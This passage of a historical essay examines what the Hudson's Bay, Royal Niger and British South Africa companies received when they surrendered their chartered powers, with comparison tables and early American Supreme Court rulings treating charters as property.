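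Charles II had granted Rupert's Land to the Hudson's Bay Company for ever, with no terms for taking it back. The Crown's later grant of Vancouver Island to the company did include such terms. The government could take the island back by repaying what the company had spent there and buying its establishments at their value. In 1858 the company sent the Colonial Office its accounts on that basis. The parties could still dispute the accounts, but they had agreed beforehand on what the payment would cover.

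### From 10 acres to 500

The blocks of land around the posts grew during the negotiations. The London Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, printed the draft terms in June 1870. The draft left the general limit for the Red River district blank, but a memorandum of 22 March 1869 allowed the company no more than 10 acres around Upper Fort Garry and 300 around Lower Fort Garry. The final agreement gave it 500 acres at each of these posts and at a third, White Horse Plain. Upper Fort Garry stood in what became the city of Winnipeg.

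The larger figures appear only in the preamble to the Privy Council's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory Order*, which brought the territory into Canada on 15 July 1870. Canada's governor-general had approved these figures in July 1869, after the Canadian Parliament had voted on the terms. Officials therefore left the figures out of the deed and the Order's numbered terms, which still give 10 and 300 acres, and protected them with a general clause about existing obligations.

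The company's list of posts outside Red River came to 45,160 acres. With the 1,500 acres at Red River, the total was 46,660, within the 50,000-acre limit set in March. As Tough points out, the company was choosing sites for future towns and farms. It did not divide the land according to the needs of the fur trade. York Factory, on Hudson Bay, received 100 acres, while Edmonton and six other posts in the Saskatchewan district received 3,000 each.

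### Who provided the cash

Canada borrowed the £300,000 and Britain guaranteed the loan. In June 1869 the Canadian House of Commons considered a resolution to borrow up to $1.46 million, the equivalent in Canadian dollars. The British Treasury guaranteed the interest, so British taxpayers would pay only if Canada did not.

Some British MPs objected even to the loan guarantee, arguing that it broke the Rupert's Land Act's promise that the terms of surrender would not impose a charge on British public funds. According to Hansard, the government replied that the clause merely left Parliament free to decide later. Edward Cardwell, who had promised the guarantee as Colonial Secretary in 1865, defended it on practical grounds. He said Britain was responsible for one of the most inaccessible regions on earth, and people kept asking it to set up a colony there at its own expense. He argued that guaranteeing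 a small loan was a cheap way to end that responsibility. The Commons agreed by 65 votes to 10.

The buyout was only part of the cost to Canada. Ministers gave the Canadian House of Commons notice of a further loan of up to £300,000 to build routes to the territory, organise a government and promote settlement.

### What the land earned

At first the land looked like a poor bargain for the company. Canada offered settlers free 160-acre farms from 1872, and no railway fully connected the region until 1885. In 1875–76 Alexander Mackenzie's government tried to buy back the company's twentieth. Ged Martin's *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?* gives the offer as £500,000 in cash or £550,000 in government bonds, for about 6.6 million acres. The company had asked for £600,000 and reluctantly agreed to the bonds, but the deal fell through.

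This failed deal is the best early evidence of what the land was worth. The price was about 1s 8d (8p) an acre. At that price, the settlement was worth £850,000, including the cash already paid but not the land around the posts. That is eight times what the Canadian delegates had said the claim was worth, and about a sixth of what the investors had hoped for.

Measuring out a twentieth of the fertile belt took until 1924. The company agreed to take fixed plots instead of drawing lots. Each township had 36 sections of one square mile. The company took one and three-quarter sections in most townships and two in every fifth, which averages exactly one-twentieth. The two sides also disagreed about where the Rocky Mountains began. The government eventually accepted the company's more generous boundary, the watershed, partly because surveying the foothills would have cost so much. When the fifty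 years ran out in 1920, much of the belt was still unsurveyed. The company then calculated that it was owed 7.08 million acres, the government said 6.45 million, and they settled on 6.64 million.

Tough added up the yearly accounts of the company's Land Department from 1873 to 1931. Its revenue was £13.24 million, including land sales, rents, and interest from buyers who paid in instalments. After expenses of £5.67 million, the surplus was £7.57 million, or 25 times the cash payment. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. The company still owned 2.4 million acres in 1931.

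The land around the posts was less than 1 per cent of the total but produced 19.3 per cent of the value of sales. In February 1882, during a property boom, the company sold 43 lots in Winnipeg for $368,800, a quarter of what Canada had paid for the whole territory. In the year to March 1913, building lots in Edmonton alone brought in £372,785, more than Canada's cash payment. The increase from 10 acres to 500 at Upper Fort Garry was therefore worth a great deal.

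Much of this money came decades after the surrender, so comparing it with the £300,000 paid in 1870 exaggerates its value. Land sales in the first two decades came to only £641,722. A rough correction is to treat the whole surplus as arriving in 1910, during the busiest period. At 5 per cent interest, the rate Canada had agreed to pay on the cash until handing it over, £7.57 million in 1910 is worth about £1.1 million in 1870. On that basis, the land was worth between three and four times the cash.

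Payment in land suited a government with little money and a great deal of territory. It also gave the company a stake in the region's success, which the East India Company's stockholders, with their guaranteed dividend, did not have. The company was still not a helpful landowner. It had not borrowed to buy the land, so it could wait while its neighbours' farms made its own plots more valuable, and it generally charged more than the railway companies did. The deed banned only exceptional taxes, so Canada recovered part of the gain through ordinary local taxes, which took £4.56 million, about a third of the Land Department's revenue.

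*Corporate Colonialism*, a factsheet from the Yellowhead Institute, an Indigenous-led research centre, gives a much higher figure of $97.5 million, made up of the cash payment and $96 million in profits from the company's land sales. The $96 million comes from earlier work by Tough covering 1891 to 1930. The factsheet elsewhere describes it as "overall net profits", which may include the fur trade and the shops. At the old exchange rate of about $4.87 to the pound, Tough's later figure for the land surplus is only $37 million, and even the gross revenue is $64 million.

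| Source | What the figure counts | Years | Amount | Adjusted for inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | Land revenue before expenses | 1873–1931 | £13.24 million (about $64 million) | No |
| Tough | Land revenue after expenses | 1873–1931 | £7.57 million (about $37 million) | No |
| Martin | Land sales | 1894–1930 | About $60 million | No |
| Yellowhead Institute | Profits, described both as land profits and as overall profits | 1891–1930 | $96 million | Not stated |

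Martin's figure fits well with Tough's gross revenue. The $96 million should not be used as a measure of what the land earned.

### The people who were not party to the sale

The sale involved the company, Canada and the British government. Nobody represented the people who lived in the territory. The deed mentions First Nations once, in a clause that leaves Canada to deal with "any claims of Indians to compensation" and relieves the company of all responsibility for those claims. The company was paid for its claim to the land without having to settle the older claims of First Nations.

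Canada had bought the company's consent to the transfer, but the company could not secure the consent of the people it claimed to govern. The Métis at Red River refused to be transferred without being consulted. They took up arms, formed a provisional government, and delayed the handover by almost seven months. Canada had to negotiate with them over land titles and create the province of Manitoba in 1870.

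First Nations leaders objected to the sale too. In 1871 the Cree chief Wikaskokiseyin, or Sweet Grass, said, "We heard our lands were sold and we did not like it". During treaty talks in 1874, another Cree leader, Paskwāw, mentioned the £300,000 to a company official and told him, "We want that money." The Canadian negotiator, Alexander Morris, answered complaints about the company's land by saying all the land belonged to the Queen.

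Canada made seven treaties with First Nations covering the region between 1871 and 1877. It paid no purchase price, but promised every man, woman and child $5 a year for ever, as well as reserves of land, schools and help to start farming. The written treaties say First Nations gave up their rights to the land. According to Moore, the chiefs and elders consistently maintained that they had agreed to share it.

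One way to compare these payments with what the company received is by their present value, which Martin calculates at 4 per cent interest, or 25 times the annual payment. Using the government's accounts for 1882, he estimates that the annuities, and feeding people at the annual payment ceremonies, normally cost $220,000 a year, which gives a present value of $5.5 million. Adding schools and half the spending on farming brings his preferred total to $7.375 million, or about $6 a square kilometre.

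Martin's total for the treaties is five times the company's cash payment, but it covers a far larger interest in the land. Mackenzie's government offered bonds worth $2.68 million for one-twentieth of the fertile belt. At that rate the whole belt was worth $53.6 million, seven times Martin's total, although the treaties covered about twice the area. Martin acknowledges that his total depends on his choices, and counting all the farming aid would raise it to $9.1 million. It also assumes that payments would continue at the normal level for 1882. By 1884 and 1885 the annuities had fallen to about $170,000 a year, which Martin links to the terrible death rate in First Nations communities.

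The Yellowhead Institute instead adds up what Canada paid. It estimates the annuities under the seven treaties at $50 million from 1871 to 2021, against $97.5 million for the company, and warns that poor records make exact figures difficult to calculate. Besides the problem with the $96 million, this compares 150 years of annuities with about 40 years of profits. A better comparison covers the same period for both. At Martin's figure of $220,000 a year, sixty years of annuities come to about $13 million. By 1931 the company had received about $38 million from the cash payment and the land surplus, and it still had land to sell. The treaty money was also divided among about 37,000 people.

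In a few cases Canada bought out a woman's $5 annuity for $50, or ten years' payments. Parliament had redeemed the East India stockholders' dividend for about nineteen years' payments. A woman's annuity would have ended when she died, which justifies some of the difference, but the stockholders had also negotiated their price forty years in advance.

Neither the company nor the First Nations had a title that Canada fully accepted. In 1888 the Judicial Committee ruled, in a dispute over timber, that the Crown had owned the treaty lands all along and that First Nations had held only a right to use them, which depended on the sovereign's goodwill. The company never faced such a ruling. An Act of Parliament required its agreement to the transfer, and its governor, Sir Stafford Northcote, was a leading politician. How much each side received for its doubtful title depended heavily on whether it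 could hold up the transfer and whether the British government would back it.

### The company after the surrender

The company carried on its fur trade, built up a large retail business, and kept selling land until 1961. Its shareholders received much of the land money directly, as repayments of capital. The company lasted until 2025, when it became insolvent. Its last assets included the original charter, which Canada had not asked for in 1869. Two wealthy Canadian families bought the charter for $18 million and promised to give it to four public museums and archives.

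## The Royal Niger and British South Africa companies, 1899 to 1923

The Royal Niger Company and the British South Africa Company asked the British government to repay money they had lost by governing in Africa, and it paid them both. The earlier payments, the East India Company's dividend and the Hudson's Bay Company's £300,000, were not based on what those companies had spent on governing.

The Royal Niger Company traded and governed along the River Niger under a charter of July 1886. By 1899 it claimed about half a million square miles of what is now Nigeria, mostly under treaties with local rulers. France disputed its frontier, and Britain sent its own troops because ministers would not leave a trading company to manage a quarrel that could end in a European war. The territory then had two administrations, one under the company and one under the army. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor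 of the Exchequer, told the Commons that this was his main reason for revoking the charter, according to Hansard.

### The four parts of £865,000

Hicks Beach had agreed the terms with Sir George Goldie, the company's governor, and set them out in a Treasury Minute of 30 June 1899. The company would give up its powers of government, its treaties, and all its land and mining rights. It would keep its trading business, including its stations, wharves and workshops. Parliament would authorise up to £865,000.

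| Part of the payment | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Redeeming a debt charged on the territory's revenue | £300,000 | £250,000 of stock, plus the 20 per cent premium due on early redemption |
| Past spending on administration that revenue had not covered | £300,000 | The company's yearly accounts, with interest at about 2 per cent |
| Land rights, mineral rights and disruption to trade | £150,000 | Negotiation |
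| Buildings, boats, stores and weapons | £115,000 | The company's books, less deductions |

The company would also receive half of the government's mineral royalties in part of northern Nigeria for ninety-nine years. One MP, Thomas Bayley, asked why the bill authorised £50,000 more than the Minute. The premium on the debt was the same amount, which probably explains the difference.

The resolution before the Commons described the money as payment for the company's "administrative powers" together with its treaties, rights and property, but none of the four parts of the calculation put a price on the power to govern. More than two-thirds of the money, £600,000, was for the cost of acquiring and running the territory, and the rest was for assets and lost trade.

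Britain borrowed £820,000, which it repaid over thirty years, and took the other £45,000 from the year's revenue. Hicks Beach called the whole sum a debt against the territories and expected them to begin repaying it before many years. But the territories had to repay only if their revenue exceeded the cost of governing them. According to Hansard (1904), the Treasury had recovered nothing by then.

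### Stock for spending before the charter

The £250,000 debt arose from spending by the National African Company, as the Royal Niger Company was called before it received its charter. The company had bought out French rivals on the lower Niger, acquired treaty rights and kept order along the river before it could levy customs duties. Before the government issued the charter, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Granville, agreed that the territory's revenue should repay this spending, up to £12,500 a year. His successor, Lord Salisbury, let the company convert the yearly charge into £250,000 of stock paying 5 per cent, which the territory would repay in 1938.

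In an answer that Hansard dates to 14 July 1899, Hicks Beach said government agents had checked these claims against the company's accounts and stopped once they had approved £250,000, although the company said it had spent much more. He therefore regarded the stock as repayment for cash already advanced. Henry Labouchere, a Liberal MP, asked why shareholders had received some of the stock as a 30 per cent bonus on their holdings.

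Hansard's *Second Reading* records that private holders had £133,000 of the stock and the company had £117,000. Thirty per cent of the company's early share capital of £443,350 is £133,005, so the privately held stock was almost exactly the amount distributed to shareholders. Both men could be right, because the shareholders paid nothing for the stock when they received it, but it represented money that their company had spent earlier.

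The premium was reasonable if Britain wanted to end the debt at once. Discounted at 4 per cent, the remaining payments up to 1938 were worth £299,000, almost exactly what Britain paid. But the debt was secured only on the revenue of the Niger territory, and neither the company nor the British Treasury had guaranteed it. Britain could have let the territory go on paying £12,500 a year. Instead, it used British taxpayers' money to redeem a debt that had depended on uncertain colonial revenue.

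### The case against paying for losses

John Dillon, an Irish nationalist MP, led the opposition and moved to cut the total to £400,000. According to Hansard, he said the company had lost £300,000 on administration in eleven years while making half a million on trade. He called the loss a "bogus deficit" and said Britain was buying the loss-making part of the business and leaving the company the profitable part.

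The customs accounts support him in one respect. In 1897 the company paid £92,971 in duties on its imports and exports, while all other traders together paid £232, so the company was collecting almost all its customs revenue from itself. It also set the tariff, so the size of its administrative deficit depended on its own decisions. Raising duties by about a quarter would have eliminated the deficit in a typical year and reduced the company's trading profit by the same amount, leaving its shareholders no better or worse off.

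However, the company did spend money on police, steamers and officials. Dillon's half a million was probably the profit left after trade had covered the losses, because subtracting the losses from it would leave only £200,000. Dividends of 6 per cent alone came to roughly £300,000 over the period, and the company had also added to its reserves. If this reading is right, the shareholders had already paid for the administration and still earned a steady return.

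The £300,000 in effect repaid the company's entire deficit. Labouchere put the yearly loss at £22,000, and twelve years of that with simple interest at 2 per cent comes to £296,000. About half of the deficit appears to have been interest on the £250,000 of stock, much of which the company itself owned. Hicks Beach described the payment more narrowly, saying it would repay the company for "unexhausted improvements", a phrase from farming law for work whose benefit a departing tenant has not yet enjoyed. The phrase suggests spending above the ordinary cost of government.

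Other members questioned the value of the assets. Sydney Buxton, a Liberal, pointed out that the company had supposedly bought its land and mineral rights out of trading profits, yet its profits after dividends had totalled only £70,000 in twelve years. Britain was paying £150,000 for those rights and for disruption to trade. The company valued all its African buildings, land, plant and boats at £113,282 in its latest balance sheet, less than the £115,000 that Britain would pay for some of them. William Allan, who had looked through the list of vessels, complained that Britain was buying old hulks and launches while the company kept its good steamers.

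Investors thought the company had done well. Its £10 shares rose from £10 in 1897 to about £20 in 1899, according to Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, although the dividend had not changed. That was a gain of about £490,000 on share capital of £493,680. The company was due to receive £565,000, excluding the redemption of the stock, so the rise suggests that shareholders put a low value on what they were giving up. The evidence is weak because the shares hardly traded, according to Hicks Beach, and the treaty with France had removed a serious danger in the meantime.

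Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, owned shares in the company, so he stopped voting on the bill, though he still spoke about how Britain would govern the territory.

### Why ministers paid

Hicks Beach argued mainly that the company had done nothing to deserve a penalty. It had not asked to give up its charter and would have been better off keeping it. It had kept the Niger out of French and German hands, risking all its capital. He thought the company would have spent less on the territory if it had expected to lose it, paying only for the administration its trade required. Dillon answered that people who invest for profit take risks, and that these investors had made their profit.

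The trading monopoly was harder to defend, because both the charter and Britain's treaty obligations on the Niger prohibited one. Yet the company had shut out almost every competitor through licences, customs rules and control of the river banks. When Buxton asked why Britain should pay £300,000 to relieve the company of a yearly loss, Hicks Beach replied that the company's powers of government had given it a practical monopoly, which it would now lose. Unlike repaying past spending, this came close to paying for the power to govern, since the monopoly was what made that power profitable.

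Critics said the company had broken its charter and deserved nothing. Hicks Beach answered that the government's lawyers had found its conduct legal. If they were right, the Crown had no ground for forfeiture and could not fairly punish the company for using powers that ministers had drafted too generously. But this does not show that the company had a right to keep earning monopoly profits or to be compensated for losing them.

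An earlier buyout had been much less generous. The Imperial British East Africa Company lost money and could not keep order in its territory, and Parliament paid it £250,000 in the 1890s. W. F. Lawrence, a Liverpool MP with an interest in that company, said its investors had recovered just over half of what they put in. Hicks Beach thought the comparison supported his case, because the Niger company had succeeded. On that reasoning, the payment to the Niger company was partly a reward for good service, not just a refund of costs.

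Dillon and Buxton both worried that if a larger loss entitled a company to a larger payment, the British South Africa Company, which was losing much more money, would one day claim much more. Dillon first suggested it might claim £5 million to £7 million, and later in the summer raised the figure to £10 million. Hicks Beach replied that Parliament would judge that company on its own record. Dillon's amendment failed by 143 votes to 57, and the Crown revoked the Niger charter on 28 December 1899.

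### Half the minerals for ninety-nine years

Goldie had once valued the company's mineral rights at £1 million, but Hicks Beach refused to value minerals in a country that nobody had properly explored. They agreed instead that the company would receive half of any royalty on minerals from the area between the Niger and a line joining the towns of Yola and Zinder. This meant they didn't have to estimate what the minerals were worth, though they still had to agree on what counted as a royalty.

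Goldie saw immediately that if the government sold mining concessions for a lump sum, there might be no royalty to share. The Treasury promised on 1 July 1899 that "royalty" would cover any profit the government made from the working of minerals, whether by selling rights or by issuing licences. In 1902 Northern Nigeria introduced three charges: royalties, a tax on mining profits, and fees for prospecting licences. The company claimed half of all three, but the government wanted to share only the royalties.

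The Colonial Office asked the Law Officers, the government's senior lawyers, to decide, and their *Rights of the Government and the Royal Niger Company as regards minerals* (1902) sets out both positions. Their advice favoured the company on nearly everything that affected its income. Although a royalty was strictly a percentage of the gross value of the minerals, they advised that the government would owe the company a share of any tax on profits, because such a tax would leave mines less able to pay royalties. The company could also claim half the licence fees, with no deduction for the cost of protecting the mines.

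The receipts were small in 1904, but tin had made them large by the Second World War. Hansard (1942) records the payments to Nigerian Properties Limited, which by then held the right to receive them.

| Financial year | Payment |
|---|---|
| 1938–39 | £96,388 |
| 1939–40 | £127,294 |
| 1940–41 | £155,998 |
| 1941–42 (revised estimate) | £170,000 |
| 1942–43 (estimate) | £228,000 |

These five payments total about £778,000, nine-tenths of the original £865,000. Discounted at 4 per cent, they were worth about £155,000 in 1900, slightly more than the £150,000 that Britain had paid for land, minerals and lost trade combined. Goldie's £1 million may still have been too high, since he was valuing all the minerals in 1899 and they brought in little income for years.

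Nigeria paid this money out of its own revenue. In 1942 Arthur Creech Jones, a Labour MP, asked what services the company provided in return. Harold Macmillan, then a junior minister, named none and described the 1899 agreement, which had another fifty-six years to run. The terms he described gave the company half of all royalties, profits taxes and licence fees. The company had argued for this broad reading of the agreement in 1902.

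### Who owned the land in Southern Rhodesia

The British South Africa Company, led by Cecil Rhodes, received its charter in October 1889. It governed Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. The Crown could withdraw the company's powers of government after twenty-five years and at ten-year intervals after that. This gave the Crown a clearer way out than the Hudson's Bay charter had, but nobody had written down who would own the unsold land or bear the company's losses when it stopped governing.

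The settlers raised the question first, in 1902, when members of the legislative council argued that if the company owned the land, it should pay tax on it. The company responded by removing land sales from its government's accounts and treating them as private income. In April 1914 the council resolved that the unsold land had never been the company's private property. The British government referred the dispute to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which reported on 29 July 1918. The law reports printed the decision the following year.

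In the Privy Council case *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), the British South Africa Company based its claim to own the land partly on the Lippert concession, which it had bought. In this 1891 document, Lobengula, the Ndebele king, gave a German financier the right to grant land to settlers. The judges held that the concession was only a personal contract to distribute land in the king's name and did not make its holder an owner. The company also argued that it had long occupied the country and sold many farms. But it had done both with the Crown's authority, so neither proved that it owned the land.

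The judges traced the Crown's title to conquest. The company's forces, with some Crown police, had defeated Lobengula in 1893, and a British company that conquers territory does so on behalf of the Crown. Britain never formally annexed the country, but the judges thought this made no difference, because the Crown had set up a government and a system of land grants there, which showed that it meant to control the land.

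Lawyers for the African inhabitants argued that the land had always been theirs and that they had never agreed to give it up. The judges compared societies by their supposed level of civilisation and doubted that the inhabitants had held anything like private property. They said the point did not matter, because the Crown could have ended any such rights after the conquest. They accepted the main argument of the settlers' elected members, that the company did not own the land, but rejected the further claim that the land must pass automatically to whatever government came next.

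### Why the Crown owed the company money

The company lost the land but won a right to repayment. The judges compared the company to an agent managing an estate. The law presumes that someone who has to spend their own money while acting on another's authority can recover it unless the two sides agree otherwise, and the judges found no such agreement here. The company could therefore go on using money from land sales to cover past and present deficits. If the Crown ended the company's rule, it would have to ensure that the company recovered the balance of its "necessary and proper" spending, from later land sales or from public funds.

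The main obstacle was that twenty years earlier the British government had rejected the company's proposal, made in February 1898, that its deficits should eventually become a public debt of the country. The judges decided that ministers had refused in order to protect a small settler population from the debt, and had not denied that the Crown might owe it. The government's counsel helped the company by accepting that legitimate deficits would have to become a public debt in time.

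The judges' treatment of the company's mineral rights is less convincing. An agent can normally expect a fee as well as expenses, but the company had asked for no fee. The judges' explanation was that good government would make its mineral rights more valuable. That could equally explain why the company was willing to bear some of the losses, yet the judges did not reduce the refund to reflect the mineral rights.

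The Privy Council's test was still stricter than the one Parliament had applied to the Niger company. Hicks Beach had reimbursed spending that he described as more than the company's trade required. The Privy Council promised to reimburse only necessary and proper costs, and left others to work out the amount.

### The Cave Commission

In July 1919 the government appointed Lord Cave to lead a commission to calculate the sum. According to The Spectator (1921), the company claimed £7,886,117 plus interest at 5 per cent. (The United Press Association's *Extra Edition Late News* gives £7,866,000, probably a copying error.) In January 1921 the commission found that £4,435,225 would have been due if the company's rule had ended on 31 March 1918. It cut the main claim by 44 per cent and refused any interest.

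The South Africa company was refused the interest it wanted on each year's deficit from the middle of that year. If the approved deficits had built up evenly between 1894 and 1918, simple interest at 5 per cent would have added about £2.7 million. The Niger company had received interest of about 2 per cent even though it had been paying dividends throughout, while the South Africa company had never paid a dividend.

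The award was also incomplete, because the value of land the company had taken for its own businesses, or given to others in exchange for shares or other benefits, still had to be deducted. Colonel Josiah Wedgwood, a Labour MP, put the area at 15,920,000 acres, and Winston Churchill, the Colonial Secretary, accepted that this was about right. Hansard (1921) reports Wedgwood's suggestion that the company might turn out to owe money to the Crown. He said the company valued land at an average of 7s 6d (37.5p) an acre, which would make the deduction £5.97 million, well above the award. He also complained that the company had offered to settle the matter for about £100,000, or a penny halfpenny an acre.

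Churchill doubted that the deduction would exceed the award, and said he could not tell how 7s 6d compared with the land's value when the company granted it. Which side owed the other money could depend on the valuation date. In 1893 Rhodes had told his volunteers that land would sell for at least 3s a morgen, a Cape measure of about 2.1 acres. At that rate the deduction is only £1.1 million, which leaves the company £3.3 million. A price of just under 5s 7d an acre would reduce the award to zero.

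*Europe and Africa*, a history of European colonial rule, notes that the Cave decision also left open who should pay. Churchill thought the country's assets would cover the payment without British taxpayers' help, while Wedgwood feared that Africans would bear the cost by losing their land.

### The settlement of 1923

In 1922, South Africa's government provisionally agreed to pay the British South Africa Company £6,215,000 plus interest if Southern Rhodesia joined South Africa. The Press Association's *Southern Rhodesia* shows that this price included all the railways and about 66 million acres of unsold land, so it is not comparable to estimates of what the company had lost by governing. Southern Rhodesia's voters chose self-government instead, and the offer lapsed.

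Britain and the company announced their own settlement in July 1923. The company would receive £3.75 million on 1 October, including £2 million that Southern Rhodesia would borrow. In return, the new colony would get the unsold land and the public buildings. If the land still covered about 66 million acres, a figure that included reserves set aside for Africans, the colony paid roughly 7d (3p) an acre. The settlers' elected members agreed to the contribution. Africans, who were most of the population and had almost no votes, did not take part.

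Britain would pay the other £1.75 million and up to £50,000 towards the last year of company rule in Northern Rhodesia. It also gave up its claim to £1,953,826 that it had lent the company for military spending during the First World War (Hansard, 1923). Nobody had decided how much of this the company owed. The settlement was therefore worth £3.75 million to the company if it owed none of the war money, and as much as £5.7 million if it owed all of it.

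The company was also to receive half the net revenue from unsold land in north-western Rhodesia for forty years. The government later chose Lusaka, in that area, as the site of a new capital. Hansard's *North Western Rhodesia Land Sales* records that in the early 1930s an MP complained that public spending would raise land prices there and that the company would take half the proceeds without having contributed.

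The company kept its large estates, its railway shares and its mineral rights throughout both Rhodesias. The mineral rights alone had brought in £129,000 the previous year, according to The Spectator (1923). The company used more than half of the £3.75 million to return capital to shareholders.

Buxton, now an earl, had been Governor-General of South Africa and had led an official inquiry into Rhodesia's future. He had thought the Niger company's price excessive in 1899, but in 1923 he told the Lords that the South Africa company had been "cut to the bone" (Hansard, 1923). The cash was 85 per cent of Lord Cave's figure, from which a deduction for land had still to be made. If that deduction was more than £685,000, or about 10d an acre, the company received more cash than the award would have given it. However, the award covered only Southern Rhodesia up to 1918, while the settlement covered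 both territories and five more years.

### Dillon's £10 million

Dillon was right that the company would ask Britain to repay its losses, and his figure of £10 million was close to the demand. The company claimed £7.9 million before interest, and simple interest over an average of twelve years would have raised that to more than £12 million. But it received £3.75 million in cash, less than half of it from British taxpayers. Even with the war loans counted in full, the settlement was worth only a little over half of Dillon's £10 million, though it was within the £5 million to £7 million he had first suggested.

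The evidence for his theory of precedent is weaker. The South Africa company had asked for its deficits to become a public debt in February 1898, more than a year before Parliament discussed the Niger terms, so it did not need the Niger company's example. The Privy Council based the right to repayment on the general law about people who spend their own money on someone else's behalf, not on the 1899 payment.

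Buxton's objection of 1899 has held up better, because a government that promises to repay a company's losses gives it little reason to limit them. The Cave Commission reduced the problem by disallowing a large part of the claim, but it was examining nearly thirty years of spending after the event. A limit agreed at the start, like Lord Granville's £12,500 a year, was much easier to enforce.

### The four settlements compared

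In all four cases the company or its stockholders kept a source of income, so the cash figures below understate what some of them received. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

| | East India Company, 1833 | Hudson's Bay Company, 1869–70 | Royal Niger Company, 1899 | British South Africa Company, 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it surrendered** | Trade, property and claims on Indian revenue | Powers of government and its claim to Rupert's Land | Powers of government, treaties, land and mineral rights, and some buildings and boats | Powers of government, and unsold land and public works in Southern Rhodesia |
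| **Form of payment** | Guaranteed dividend, then redemption | Cash and land | Cash, redemption of debt, and a share of mineral revenue | Cash, release from war loans, and a share of land revenue |
| **Amount** | £630,000 a year for forty years, then £12 million | £300,000, one-twentieth of the fertile belt, and land around its posts | £865,000, and half the mineral revenue from part of northern Nigeria for ninety-nine years | £3.75 million, up to £1.95 million in war loans, and half the net land revenue from north-western Rhodesia for forty years |
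| **Who paid** | Indian taxpayers, and a fund taken from the Company's own assets | Canada, using a loan that Britain guaranteed | British taxpayers; Nigeria paid the mineral share | Southern Rhodesia paid £2 million of the cash and Britain paid the rest; Northern Rhodesia shared its land revenue |
| **How the figure was set** | The existing dividend, without a valuation of the property | Terms from the Colonial Secretary, to accept or reject | Terms of the debt, company accounts and negotiation | Negotiation, after a court ruling and an official calculation of past losses |
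| **What it kept** | The government of India, until 1858 | Its fur trade and trading posts | Its trading business, stations and wharves | Mineral rights, estates and railway shares |

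## When American courts treated a charter as property, 1819 to 1893

Unlike British courts, American courts could overturn a law that took back a company's rights. The US Constitution forbids the states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts", and in 1819 the Supreme Court ruled that a charter could be such a contract. Over the next seventy-four years, the Court worked out which rights a government had to pay for when it took them back. Most of the disputes were about franchises, which are rights a state grants to do something others may not, such as charging tolls.

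### Dartmouth College and the right to refuse

In 1769 the Crown chartered Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, which grew out of a charity school that Eleazar Wheelock had founded for Native Americans. Twelve trustees ran the college and chose their own successors. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the trustees sided with the Federalist party, and the Jeffersonians who won the state elections of 1816 were determined to gain control of the college. They passed laws that raised the number of trustees to twenty-one and let the governor and his council choose the new ones. The laws also created a board of twenty-five overseers that could veto the trustees' main decisions. The old trustees sued.

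Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the Dartmouth College trustees. Donors had given property because they trusted the charter, so he thought the transaction had every element of a contract. New Hampshire had broken that contract by replacing the donors' wishes with its own. Marshall limited the ruling to contracts about property or something else of value, which left the states free to reorganise their own institutions of government.

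In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Justice Joseph Story went further and saw no difference in principle between a franchise and a piece of land. Once a state had granted either, it could not take it back, even if the owner had paid nothing. He thought a legislature would break a bank's charter if it chose the directors itself instead of letting the stockholders elect them, so the protection covered control of a company as well as its money. Story allowed two exceptions. A company could forfeit its charter by misusing or not using it, and a state could alter a charter if it had reserved that power in the original grant.

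According to a note at the end of the U.S. Supreme Court report, French lawyers had argued over the same question in 1786, when merchants attacked the new French East India Company's monopoly. The company's lawyers said that an exclusive privilege was property the king could not take back, because shareholders received it in return for risking their capital in a hazardous trade. The merchants' lawyers seemed to accept that a properly issued charter was irrevocable, but denied that this one had been complete. French investors therefore had much the same legal argument as the Dartmouth trustees, but no court that could enforce it against the king.

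The Supreme Court declared the state's laws invalid without putting a price on Dartmouth's charter. The $20,000 the college won was damages from William Woodward, an official who had defected to the new board. A state that needed a company's consent to change its charter might have to pay whatever the company asked, as Canada found with the Hudson's Bay Company fifty years later.

### Reserved powers

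State legislatures used Story's second exception and began to write a power to amend or repeal into new charters, and later into general laws and state constitutions that covered every charter they granted. A company that accepted a charter on these terms had agreed that the state could change it, so it could not easily claim that the state had broken a contract.

The Supreme Court considered how far such a clause went in *Bridge Company v. United States*, a case from the early 1880s that the Court described at length in 1893. In 1869 Congress had consented to a bridge over the Ohio River between Newport and Cincinnati, but reserved the right to withdraw its consent if the bridge obstructed shipping. The company spent a large amount on a drawbridge. In 1871, before it was finished, Congress demanded a higher bridge. The Court held, by four votes to three, that the government owed nothing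 for the change.

Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that the company had accepted a revocable permission, along with the risk that its property would lose value if Congress revoked that permission. Congress could therefore use its reserved power to end the permission without paying, but Waite added that it could not use the withdrawal to appropriate the company's property, including the bridge.

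### Destroying a franchise without repealing it

Massachusetts made the Charles River Bridge company's charter worthless without revoking it. In 1785 the state let the company build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown and collect tolls for forty years, after which the state would own the bridge. It extended the term to seventy years in 1792, in the same Act that authorised another bridge between one and two miles away. In 1828 it chartered the Warren Bridge, which began about 260 feet from the old bridge on the Charlestown side. The new company had to hand its bridge to the state once tolls had covered its costs, and within six years regardless. By the time the Supreme Court decided the Charles River Bridge case, the Warren Bridge was free to cross.

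In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Massachusetts had broken no promise. Courts had to resolve any ambiguity in a public grant in the public's favour, and the company's charter did not mention competing bridges. The company still had its bridge and its legal right to charge tolls, and had lost only its customers. Taney also worried that if courts started to imply promises against competition, the owners of old turnpike roads would demand payment from the railways and canals that had replaced them.

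The company received nothing for the loss of up to twenty-eight years of tolls. It had to base its case on contract because the constitutional rule requiring payment for a taking did not yet bind the states. Its only relief was on the annual payment it owed Harvard College for the loss of an old ferry, since the Warren Bridge company had to pay half of it, £100 a year.

An explicit ban on competing bridges in the charter could have changed the result. An editor's note in the official report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* describes a later case in which a charter banned any other bridge within two miles, and the Court held that the legislature could not break that promise. But courts read even these promises narrowly. The note cites another decision that an exclusive right to run a toll bridge did not prevent the state from authorising a ferry.

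### Buying a franchise from an unwilling owner

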